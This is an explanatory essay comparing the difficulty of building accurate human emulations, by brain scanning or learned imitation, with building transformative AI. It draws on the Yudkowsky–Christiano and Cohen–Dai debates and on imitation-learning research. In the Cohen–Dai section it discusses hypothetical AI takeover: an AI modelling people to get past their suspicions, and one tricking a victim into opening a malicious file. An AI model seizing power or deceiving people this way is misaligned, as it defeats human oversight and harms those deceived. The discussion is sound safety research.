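# Is accurate human emulation easier or harder to build than transformative AI?

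## What counts as accurate human emulation and as transformative AI

An accurate human emulation is software that thinks and acts enough like a person to stand in for them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about which is easier to build. The question matters most to people who work on AI safety, because some of them hope to have emulated humans available before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. The debate tends to turn into one about definitions, because a rough imitation of nobody in particular and an exact copy of a named individual are very different engineering projects, and "easier" can mean at least three things.

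### Two routes

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes brain emulation as scanning one particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. If the model is faithful enough, it behaves essentially as the brain did. On a small scale, researchers have mapped the fruit fly's connectome, meaning its neurons and the synapses that join them, and have built models of the whole brain from that map. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says these models successfully predict neural responses and how the circuits behind feeding and grooming work.

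Learned imitation trains a model on records of what people say and do, without modelling the brain. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the model learns to predict a person's next action from the situation, then takes the actions it predicts. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, describes a setup in which a group of people in a house with a computer see images, videos and audio files and can respond by typing. What they type counts as action, and everything between actions counts as observation. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the record. The policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything observed so far. Once the policy is good enough, the builders freeze it and can run many copies of it, much faster than human thought.

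Some projects combine the goal of emulation with the training methods of AI. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists intend to collect over five years. The article reports open questions about whether the model would be useful or even feasible.

### The same behaviour, or the same causes of behaviour

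Specialists in brain emulation use the word "emulation" more strictly than the definition above does. For them a simulation matches what a system puts out, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causes of that output, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state $x$ that changes by a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ come in, and let a function $g$ turn the state into output:

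$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes a system that matches the outputs only because $G$ was trained to produce them.

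By this standard, most learned imitations are simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would either recall the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. In May 2026, Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, told the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

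A diary records very little about a person, and the argument loses some of its force as the record gets richer, though how much is an empirical question. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that has to be measured against the biological original, so calling a system an emulation doesn't imply that it is accurate. A model can resemble the original poorly even if it has the right kind of internal structure, and it can resemble the original well with a very different structure as long as nobody asks it anything unusual. It therefore makes sense to count both routes as human emulation and then ask how close each system comes to the original.

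### Grades of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original on a stated measure and over a stated horizon. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of successive steps, that the emulation runs without correction. A claim about fidelity is almost meaningless without a horizon. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical system that is just like a human for about 30 seconds but then slowly drifts into something else, because its builders filled the gaps in their knowledge of the brain with their own learning rules.

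The least demanding target is a generic human. Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" emulation would have the full range of typical human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, without reproducing any particular person. Brain emulation is a long way from even this. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* names BAAIWorm, a model of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. It reproduces basic crawling and swimming movements, but it cannot learn and does not match any individual worm.

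The next grade is emulating a particular person for an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test that suits this grade: the emulation passes if people who know the original person question it and cannot tell which of the two is answering. This may be a modest requirement for a learned imitation that only has to hold a typed conversation, but it is already difficult for a brain emulation, because a brain keeps learning as it runs. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, but the synapses between them strengthen and weaken over seconds, and more durably over minutes and hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones. Most existing models leave out these slower changes. According to the memo, a "frozen" emulation without them might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

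Emulating a particular person over months of learning is much harder. It requires the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. The memo argues that small errors in these rules would leave an emulation coherent and recognisable but shift its learning, moods and personality, much as years on a strong drug might. Learned imitation has a similar difficulty. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* distinguishes what a person knows from how the person figures out something new, and credits language models with only the former. A model trained on a chemist's papers has not necessarily learned how the chemist would react to six months of failed experiments.

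The last grade is an exact match, and taken literally it is out of reach. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a circuit of three neurons can already be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until the behaviour differs visibly. Any copy of a brain will probably drift from the original for this reason alone. They suggest a softer standard: the errors of the model should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done. The corresponding standard for a learned imitation concerns probabilities. If a person in some situation takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the imitation takes it with probability $q(a)$, the usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

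$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every action. *Just Imitate Humans?* takes this as the quantity to minimise. Nobody can observe $p$ directly, of course, since a person meets each exact situation only once.

The order of difficulty among these grades depends on the route. Someone copying a brain has to solve learning before the emulation can work for a day, even as a generic human, but the scan then supplies much of what makes the copy a particular person. Someone training on records gets a fluent generic human early, but may still be unable to emulate a particular person over months.

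### Transformative AI

The definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of the following would do:

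- AI that can perform every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

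In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He was trying to correct readers who, as often happens, take "transformative AI" to mean something smaller, on the scale of a "fourth industrial revolution" in business writing. He also explained that the forecast is about when AI developments more or less lock in a change on the scale of the original industrial revolution, which could be decades before most of the effects appear.

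By this definition, transformative AI doesn't have to resemble a person. Karnofsky says an AI system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so he considers the bar lower than that for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that speeds up chemistry tenfold but cannot hold a conversation might qualify as transformative. An accurate human emulation, however, has to reproduce a person's weaknesses as well as their strengths.

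Emulated people who did most of the world's work at ordinary wages would themselves be transformative AI, so the comparison only makes sense against transformative AI reached by some other means. The overlap may be smaller than this suggests, because the 2026 memo estimates that a human brain emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, far above ordinary wages. Emulated scientists could still qualify as transformative AI through their research.

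### Three meanings of "easier"

"Easier" most naturally means built sooner. It can also mean cheaper to build, or possible to build with less advanced AI, so that human engineers with modest tools could manage it. People switch between these meanings, and the answer can depend on which one they use.

Take cost and time. Schons, in an estimate that the 2026 memo quotes, puts the first human brain emulation at tens of billions of dollars, provided that emulations of much smaller brains succeed first, and allows that the true cost could easily be ten times higher. The memo sets AI spending at hundreds of billions. Brain emulation could therefore turn out to be the cheaper project and still finish later, because much of the work consists of growing, slicing and staining tissue, and money speeds up only some of that. (The comparison is loose, since AI spending also pays for a great deal besides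 progress towards transformative AI.)

There is an even sharper difference between how soon emulation arrives and whether it requires advanced AI. Suppose that in one future AGI arrives in 2030 and helps its makers emulate a human brain by 2032, while in another, governments halt AI development and neuroscientists emulate a human brain without AGI in 2055. Emulated people exist 23 years sooner in the first future, but only in the second is emulation easier in the sense that matters to someone who wants them to exist before powerful AI. The dates are invented, but the first pattern is close to the memo's estimate that emulation would take decades of work without AGI, or something like one to several years after AGI arrives.

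### Why the order matters

The hope behind emulation is that copied people would keep their human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) calls brain emulation a possible route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and asks whether a concerted effort could produce it early enough to reduce the danger from AI without human values. The workshop's organisers acknowledge that this strategy fails if AGI comes very soon. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) rejects six arguments that advanced AI trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

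An emulation keeps a person's values only to the extent that it copies the person faithfully. For brain emulations patched with machine learning, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the more of the system comes from training for usefulness, the less reason there is to expect it to care about what people care about. Even a faithful copy is no better than the person copied, and the 2026 memo expresses doubt that emulations would be obviously more trustworthy than AI.

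The main positions on the question, some of them compatible with each other, are these:

- Exact imitation of a person is a harder feat than outperforming one, so transformative AI comes first.
- Imitating people is about as hard as building general AI, because, as *Just Imitate Humans?* puts the case, a general AI has to model a world with people in it anyway.
- Engineers can copy a brain part by part, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose, with little understanding of how intelligence arises from the parts.
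- Brain emulation will follow AGI by a year or more, and by then it will cost too much to compete with AI at cognitive work, which is the 2026 memo's view.
- Trying to put brain emulation first backfires, according to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, because partial emulations hand useful algorithms to AI developers long before anyone has a whole one.
- An imitation with moderate errors may be good enough, a view that one side defends in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?* on the ground that slightly wrong human values are still roughly human.

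## The case that exact imitation is harder than outperforming people

The fullest case that exact imitation is harder came in a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Both work on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano had proposed a form of amplification, which means combining many imitations of people to get more ability than one person has. In his version, developers train a model to imitate a person working for a day, let many copies work on a problem together, train a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeat.

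Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, saw the appeal of exact imitation. A system trained to score well on a test may score well and still do something harmful that the test doesn't check for, whereas an exact imitation of a decent person has only that person's faults. But this advantage requires the imitation to be exact, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that exact imitation is in general "a bigger ask than superior capability".

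### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

Yudkowsky's main example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He thinks it is harder to build a program whose moves a scholar of Shusaku's games couldn't tell from Shusaku's own than to build one that beats Shusaku in a match. A program built to win can use any style of play that works. The rules of Go determine who won, and the program can practise against itself as often as its builders like. To imitate Shusaku, a program has to reproduce his taste and his mistakes, and its builders have only the surviving game records to work from.

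The other example is a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitation needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own. Turing noticed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He treated this as a serious objection to his own test, which might fail a machine that thinks well but differently from a person. To pass, a program has to be as slow as a person and make the same kinds of mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100.

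The calculator example supports a weaker claim than the Go example does. People can neither imitate nor outperform a calculator at arithmetic, so both tasks are hard. The example shows that greater overall intelligence doesn't bring the ability to imitate something with different strengths.

Yudkowsky also claims that a machine able to pass a strong version of the Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human on Earth, since it would need every human ability in addition to its own. He adds the important qualification that it needs only the abilities a person could display before the test ends. Turing's own forecast was that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, and almost no human abilities come up in that time.

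The phrase "in addition to its own" also assumes a machine that works differently from a person and has to model one from outside. But Turing described how a digital computer with enough storage and speed, given the complete table of how some machine moves from state to state, can mimic that machine so well that no interrogator could tell them apart. Nobody has to be cleverer than the machine to do this. The argument therefore applies to learned imitation and has much less force against brain emulation, where the builders hope to read something like that table out of the brain itself.

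### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), after language models had become fluent. Developers train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people wrote, and he argues that this can take more intelligence than writing the text did. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a person can make up a string of nonsense words with hardly any thought, but a mind that could give the next word a 20 percent chance in advance would have to know the speaker extremely well. Such a mind could also play the speaker, errors included, as an actress might, without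 being prone to those errors itself.

This seems a good argument that human text doesn't cap a model's ability at the human level, but a weaker argument that imitation is hard. The difficulty in both cases comes from guessing what one particular person has already decided in private. A model that only has to imitate the person can choose its own primes, multiply them and write out the same kind of list, and nobody comparing the two lists could tell which came from the person. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the same essay that predicting a particular output generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. The extra difficulty comes from a training method that scores the model on predicting a particular writer's text without access to what that writer was thinking.

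### From representing a brain to superintelligence

In the most ambitious step of his 2018 argument, Yudkowsky says that an AI that learns to imitate people perfectly must be able to learn models that include "systems equivalent to entire human brains". He sees no way that such an AI isn't already a superintelligence.

The argument is roughly that a perfect imitation needs a model about as complex as the brain behind the behaviour. The learner has to pick that model out from a vast number of others of similar size, using only what can be observed from outside. A learner that can do this can presumably also find models that are superb at engineering, which is a less exact requirement. Somebody could therefore build superhuman AI before anybody finishes the imitation. Yudkowsky concludes that Christiano's plan might face a dangerous delay between the first AI that can do great harm and the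 first usable imitation, and that an untrusted superintelligence would be needed to make the plan's building blocks.

The argument is weakest where it moves from representing a human brain to exceeding one. If a learner can reach models equivalent to a human brain, it can produce something with human abilities, but that doesn't show it can produce anything with greater abilities. Natural selection found human brains without being intelligent, although it needed an enormous number of trials. The step could still hold when evidence is scarce, as with the model trained on a diary, because inferring the rest of a person from a few years of typing may well take superhuman insight.

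In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (last updated in 2025), Yudkowsky argues that words capture only the surface of human thought and that no dataset can contain what lies underneath. He says a model trained only on human words could become powerful if it contained "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but it would then no longer work the way human thought does.

### Christiano's answer

Christiano conceded most of this. He replied "Totally agree" to the passage about Shusaku and the Turing test, called perfect imitation implausible, and said his plan had never relied on it for safety. He planned to train imperfect imitations that would "mess up all over the place" but would not search for harmful ways to get results, and to have smarter systems oversee weaker ones.

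He had his own reason to doubt exact imitation, which he gives in his essay *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks, succeeding in about three seconds in 95 percent of trials and toppling the pile in the rest. A robot can stack the blocks too, but only slowly, in ten seconds. It can topple them just as the person does. If its builders train it to match the person as closely as possible, it should fail every single time. It then does what the person does in 5 percent of trials, whereas a robot that always stacked slowly would never do what the person does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the robot's actions, is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that. (Averaged over the person's actions instead, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, since it can't produce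 a three-second success.)

The builders want the system to succeed slowly, because that is more useful even though it imitates people less accurately. A system that lacks even one of the necessary abilities can't match people exactly, and the closest match it can produce may be useless. Christiano therefore expects most realistic systems to fall short of exact mimicry in any rich domain.

Language models later made Christiano more hopeful about a related question, whether training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he put the chance at something like 50-50 and called the argument about hidden thought "fairly plausible" but far from obvious. He also noted that developers have plenty of options between copying individual steps of reasoning and training purely on results.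 These claims concern imitation good enough to be useful, so perfect imitation could still come much later or never.

### A threshold and a match

Without the examples, the argument compares the sizes of two sets. Let $h$ be the person's policy, and let $V(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns. To match the person's skill, builders can use any policy in the set

$$S = \{\pi : V(\pi) \ge V(h)\}$$

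To imitate the person, they need one from

$$M = \{\pi : D(h \,\|\, \pi) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $D$ is the divergence over a whole game and $\varepsilon$ is some small number. A commenter who signs as Eli put this in plain words: there are many ways to be as skilled as someone, and few ways, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

Take a game in which a player makes 40 moves, and suppose that each turn offers three good moves, all equally good. One person picks them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Another player picks among the three at random, and is exactly as strong. On a single move the divergence between them is

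$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{1/3} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{1/3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1/3} \approx 0.30$$

A nat is a unit of evidence on a natural logarithmic scale: one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72, so 0.30 nats multiply them by about 1.35. Nobody would notice that on one move, but over 40 moves it adds up to 11.9 nats. Suppose a judge who knows the person's habits watches the person play one game, starting at even odds on which of the two players it is. The judge will typically end up at odds near 140,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer, though in about a third of games the odds will fall outside the range from 1,700 to 1 up to 12 million to 1. The result of the game doesn't help the judge, since both players win equally often.

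A policy that matches a person in every situation also has that person's skill, so exact imitation is at least as hard as *equalling* the person. The random player shows that the reverse doesn't hold. This doesn't prove that exact imitation is harder than *outperforming* the person, because a perfect copy of Shusaku would beat Shusaku only about half the time. But it is usually easy to make a software copy better than the original, by giving it more time to think or letting several copies confer. So a team that can imitate a person exactly can probably outperform that person soon afterwards, but it may outperform them long before it can imitate them.

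### When somebody supplies examples

A task with fewer right answers is harder only for someone who is guessing. A six-digit lock has a million possible codes, so a thief who can only try codes needs about half a million attempts on average, while a thief who watches the owner open it needs one. Training a program to imitate a person is more like watching the owner, because the records contain the person's choice at every step, whereas a program that learns from results alone gets only one win or loss per game.

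In the 40-move game, records make imitation almost trivial if the person has the same 70-20-10 habit at every turn. The imitator only has to count how often the person makes each choice, without knowing why the moves are good or even what counts as winning. Frequencies estimated from $n$ recorded choices among three options are off by about $1/n$ nats a move on average, once $n$ is fairly large. Five recorded games supply 200 choices, which brings the divergence down to about 0.2 nats over a whole game and leaves the judge with odds of roughly 1.2 to 1.

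In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) called imitation a dominant way of training AI, since object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. But the translation systems didn't have to copy one particular translator.

A real player's habits also depend on the position, the opponent and much else, and hardly any position after the opening comes up twice. If it takes $d$ separate numbers to describe the habits, the error per move is about $d/2n$ by the same approximation. With $d$ at 10,000, the imitator would need a million recorded moves, or 25,000 games, to match the accuracy it reached above with five games. Models can need fewer of the person's moves if they learn what people have in common from everyone else's records, but this helps least with the habits peculiar to that person.

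Even plentiful examples may not produce a match. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) studies neural networks, called students, that learn by copying the outputs of another network, the teacher. Students often end up with very different predictions from the teacher's, even though they are trained on the probabilities it gives to each answer and have the capacity to match it perfectly. In self-distillation, where student and teacher have the same design, the student's accuracy on new data improves because it fails to match the teacher. For large models, an accuracy gap remains between student and teacher, so closer copying does go with better performance. These networks are very different from people, but the self-distillation result is a direct example of a copy improving on its original more easily than matching it.

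Confirming that an imitation matches the person also takes many comparisons. Suppose an imitation is perfect except that it puts one millionth of its probability on outputs the person would never produce. Each comparison with the real person then yields about a millionth of a nat of evidence, so it takes some seven million comparisons to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that something is wrong. Yudkowsky got about the same figure for Christiano's plan, in which each comparison takes a day of human thought, and then doubled it to allow for many candidate models. Seven million days is about 19,000 years. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad model, and he considered finding it a tricky maths problem, less worrying than the others they faced.

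So the comparison depends heavily on how well each task must be done. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made a general version of this complaint in the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that it makes little sense to call one task harder than another until each has a performance threshold. GPT-4, a language model of that year, predicted text better than people could but couldn't do what people do. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea that training on human text can't produce more than human ability.

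His 2018 claim is about perfect imitation, and for that standard it is probably right if builders have to learn a person from records. He gave no estimate for lower standards, but he suspected that builders would have to degrade the imitation a long way before it stopped being "an enormous ask", and that by then the thing they were imitating might not be very intelligent, or human, or known to be good. He thought that even imitating people with an IQ of 90 for one day, well enough that the imitations would stay intelligent and well-meaning inside a huge bureaucracy of copies, would take a general AI that can think about whole minds of roughly that kind.

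## The case that imitating people is no harder than building general AI

Michael Cohen, who later wrote *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* with Marcus Hutter, started from a premise similar to Yudkowsky's but concluded that imitating people and building a general AI looked about equally difficult, in both the data and the intelligence required. He made the argument in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the 2019 post about recording a household of people at a computer. A general AI that acts in the world has to model minds too, he argued, because it can't predict a world full of people without predicting people, while an imitator can't predict the household without modelling what its members believe about the world.

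The general AI also needs a separate planner. Cohen compared the imitator with a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such a system needs a model of the world and a way to choose actions with it. Choosing well against opponents who are also choosing is, in general, a very hard computing problem (PSPACE-complete), and the known methods take exponentially long in the worst case. Cohen conceded that shortcuts help a lot and that plans don't have to be perfect. But an imitator doesn't need a separate planner, since a good enough model of the people it imitates includes whatever planning they do.

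### The exchange with Wei Dai

Cohen's main critic in the thread was Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for many years. Dai began with an argument close to Yudkowsky's. Imitations accurate enough to be safe are a much smaller target than human-level general AI, and they need more specific and more expensive data. (He was less sure that they would cost more to run.)

When Cohen answered that both systems have to model people, Dai replied that he expected developers to apply a great deal of computing power to a fairly stupid search method, such as simulated evolution or the gradual error correction that trains neural networks. That method would only have to find a smart learner to produce general AI, because the learner would then find out about people for itself. But to produce a safe imitation, it would have to find an accurate model of people directly, which would take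 far more human data.

Cohen objected that Dai had compared a general AI that hadn't yet learned about the world with a predictor that had already learned about people. General intelligence and sequence prediction (working out what comes next in any series) are both ways of learning. If a stupid search can find a smart general agent, it can also find a smart sequence predictor, which can then learn about people efficiently. Cohen thought the predictor would, if anything, be easier to find, because intelligence itself requires prediction and because mimicry is much more common in nature than general intelligence.

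This seems a good answer to the claim that imitation needs a cleverer algorithm. It doesn't settle how much data accurate imitation needs, since even an excellent learner needs more evidence to copy someone closely than to copy them roughly.

Dai also argued that a general AI can model people as roughly as its task allows, while an imitator has to model them in full whatever its task, including their characteristic slips and which particular picture triggers an old memory. Dai thought this detail would be wasted effort for most of the work people want an AI to do, and that imitations would therefore be uncompetitive.

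Cohen replied that a predictor only has to cover situations that actually arise. If someone shows the household a video and asks whether anything fishy is going on, the predictor has to predict their answer, but not how they would run an espionage service. An agent choosing between plans has to predict what people would do under each one, including the plans it will reject. Cohen also expected an imperfect model to get the quirks wrong first, because the task and the usual human approach to it determine most of what people do at work. He considered such errors harmless.

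He also sketched a design in which the people themselves handle whatever is new. The predictor keeps many candidate models of the household, $p_i$, gives each a probability $w_i$, and predicts with their weighted average $m$. Before each action it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the people would do:

$$G = \sum_i w_i \, D(p_i \,\|\, m)$$

If $G$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the real people choose the action and the predictor learns from it. Otherwise the predictor acts for them. No term in the sum is negative, so the term for the true model $p$, with probability $w$, can't be larger than the whole sum. Whenever the predictor acts, therefore,

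$$D(p \,\|\, m) \le \frac{G}{w} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

If $w$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 nats, the divergence on that action is at most 0.01 nats. The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates, and small divergences can still add up over a long run. The people also have to stay on call, which matters if the imitation runs much faster than they do.

### Whether taking power requires a model of people

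Dai's main worry was that dangerous AI would arrive before accurate imitations of people. Imitations must be very accurate before anyone can use them to prevent dangerous AI, but an AI may be dangerous without that accuracy. Developers would use it for the tasks it did well, and Dai doubted that it would need a detailed model of people to kill everyone.

Cohen conceded that human-level performance on some tasks is easier to reach than a model of a human. Learning by reward takes far less data than modelling a person in chess, and somewhat less in driving. But he thought taking over the world was different, because an AI would have to predict how people would plan against it and work out how to get past their suspicions. For that it would need a model of "the smart part of the human", as an imitator would. Cohen suggested that this might be the crux of their disagreement.

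Dai pointed to multiplayer video games, where AI trained by reward tends to reach human level before anyone builds a human imitation that plays as well. Cohen answered that game-playing programs usually model their opponents as playing much as they do themselves, which takes little extra work. An AI can't rely on this shortcut when it deals with people whose position and abilities differ from its own.

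Later in the thread, Cohen let $h$ be the number of steps of experience that an idealised learner needs before it can predict human behaviour, and $h + d$ the number it needs before it can take over the world. An imitator needs about $h$. Cohen expected $d$ to be much smaller than $h$, so learning about people would take most of the steps in both cases.

The notation builds in the assumption that takeover can't come before $h$. Dai's position amounts to saying that a rougher model of people, available after some smaller number of steps $h'$, would be enough. Cohen imagined a careful team with $f$ times the computing power of its reckless rivals. If time is proportional to steps divided by computing power, the careful team finishes first when

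$$\frac{h}{f} < h' + d$$

With twice the computing power and a negligible $d$, the careful team loses only if a rough model takes less than half as much experience as a good one. Neither of them had an estimate of $h'/h$.

Dai also argued that two systems can be equally good at modelling people but not equally powerful. Suppose a general AI and an imitator can each model one person perfectly, and both are trying to trick the same victim into opening a malicious file. The general AI models the victim, so it can test messages on the model until one works. The imitator models the trickster it was built to copy, so it has only that trickster's vague idea of the victim. Cohen accepted that the general AI would be far better at this, but thought the relevant question was when an imitation could do the job at a human level.

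The argument so far concerns AI that can seize power, which is a different threshold from transformative AI. Under Karnofsky's definition, a system could be transformative by doing the work of human scientists, and much of that work needs little insight into anyone's plans. Dai argued that developers could probably build a profitable general AI for jobs that don't involve modelling people, using less computing power than a good imitation needs, and then use the income to expand. Cohen called this a good point and didn't contest it. Cohen's argument therefore applies best to politics, persuasion and strategy, and poorly to fields like chemistry.

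Dai also objected to the argument where it is strongest. He granted, for the time being, that an AI seizing power has to model human strategic reasoning. But he argued that a safe imitation also has to capture human *values* accurately, while a dangerous AI needs to know little more about them than that they differ from its own and that people will therefore probably resist it. Cohen thought moderate errors about values would do little harm. If he is wrong, the safe imitation is harder to build than the dangerous AI, even by his own account of what each has to model.

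### Learning from a teacher

Whatever it has to model, an imitator has the advantage of someone to learn from. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, prove that learning this way can take exponentially fewer attempts than learning from reward alone.

They construct a family of problems with $H$ stages, two possible actions, $2^H - 1$ states and a result that arrives only at the end, like a path that forks at every step. A learner that sees only results can make on the order of $2^H/\epsilon^2$ attempts and still have at most a two-thirds chance of finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. A learner that has seen the states an expert passed through in one run, but not the expert's actions, needs only on the order of $H$ attempts. At each fork it tries one action. If it reaches the same state as the expert, it continues, and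 if not, it knows the other action was right.

With 20 stages there are 19 forks and 524,288 possible end points. The learner with a demonstration can make at most 19 wrong turns before it has learned the whole route, and it doesn't need to learn what the reward is. If the recording included the expert's actions, the learner wouldn't need any practice.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, assumes a more helpful teacher. The learner can ask how much loss each choice will lead to if an expert takes over afterwards. On a forking path, each answer rules out half of the remaining routes. Regret is the total loss from the learner's mistakes over $N$ attempts. With $S$ states, it is at least of order $\sqrt{SN}$ for any method that learns from reward alone, and at most of order $\ln S$ with the teacher. For 20 levels and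 100 million attempts, these bounds are about ten million and 14, leaving out constant factors.

These problems were built to make the gap as large as possible, and they assume an expert who plays perfectly. For general problems with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues find a smaller but still substantial gap. They also ran simulated control tasks, including one where the learner had to swing a two-part pendulum upright within 200 steps. A randomly initialised network almost never earned any reward on this task, and the standard reward methods often failed to improve. The learner with a teacher ended up 5.8 percent better than the teacher, and in a pole-balancing task it ended up 25 percent better.

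That last result limits how much the argument supports Cohen. Both papers measure success by how well the learner performs the task, so they show that a teacher makes it easier to become good at something, but not that it is easy to become indistinguishable from the teacher. In the forking path example, the two goals coincide because the expert's route is the best one. But people are not optimal, and a team that only wants a powerful AI can train it on human demonstrations and then improve it beyond the demonstrators. Teachers therefore make general AI easier to build as well.

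### Language models as a test of the order

Something like this has happened with language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reward. The model produces answers, a checker or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to the original text predictor. The resulting models are good at mathematics and programming.

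Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the reward stage depends on earlier training. They rewarded several versions of Alibaba's Qwen language models for producing a particular line from a film. A version that already produced the line 3.5 percent of the time did so 99.9 percent of the time after training, and one that started at 0.5 percent reached 10 percent. Another version, which never produced the line in 10,000 samples, still never did after training, because a model that never produces the line gets no reward to learn from.

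There is a theoretical counterpart in Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the best policy that training could reach. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

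Roughly, this is how many answers one must draw from the pretrained model before a very good one turns up by chance. For a simplified class of models, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework has to draw at least on the order of

$$\min\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\}$$

samples, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Poor coverage raises the amount of computation but not necessarily the number of answers that somebody has to score.

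Much of these systems' ability therefore comes from pretraining on human text, which is good evidence for part of Cohen's position. Developers searching for general AI did use sequence prediction, the algorithm was simple enough for them to find, and the resulting systems learned a great deal about people in the process. Developers did not first build the learner Dai describes, which becomes smart and only then learns about people.

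The order of training is much weaker evidence of when an *accurate* imitation will arrive. Pretraining produces a rough predictor of millions of writers, which is far from an accurate imitation of one person over months. Developers started training with reward before the imitation was accurate, because a rough one was enough to start from. This is close to what Dai feared, that cruder modelling of people would feed into general AI before the accurate version was finished.

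Nor does it show that general AI has to start from human data at all. Clay and colleagues found that a more informative reward can make up for a weak start. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that was right 4 percent of the time reached only 10 percent when the researchers rewarded it for correct final answers alone, but 92 percent when it also got credit for intermediate steps. (An AI judge gave the credit by checking for parts of a known solution, so there was still a teacher of sorts. Partial credit also had limits: when the researchers had first trained the model to avoid the right answer, it stayed at zero.)

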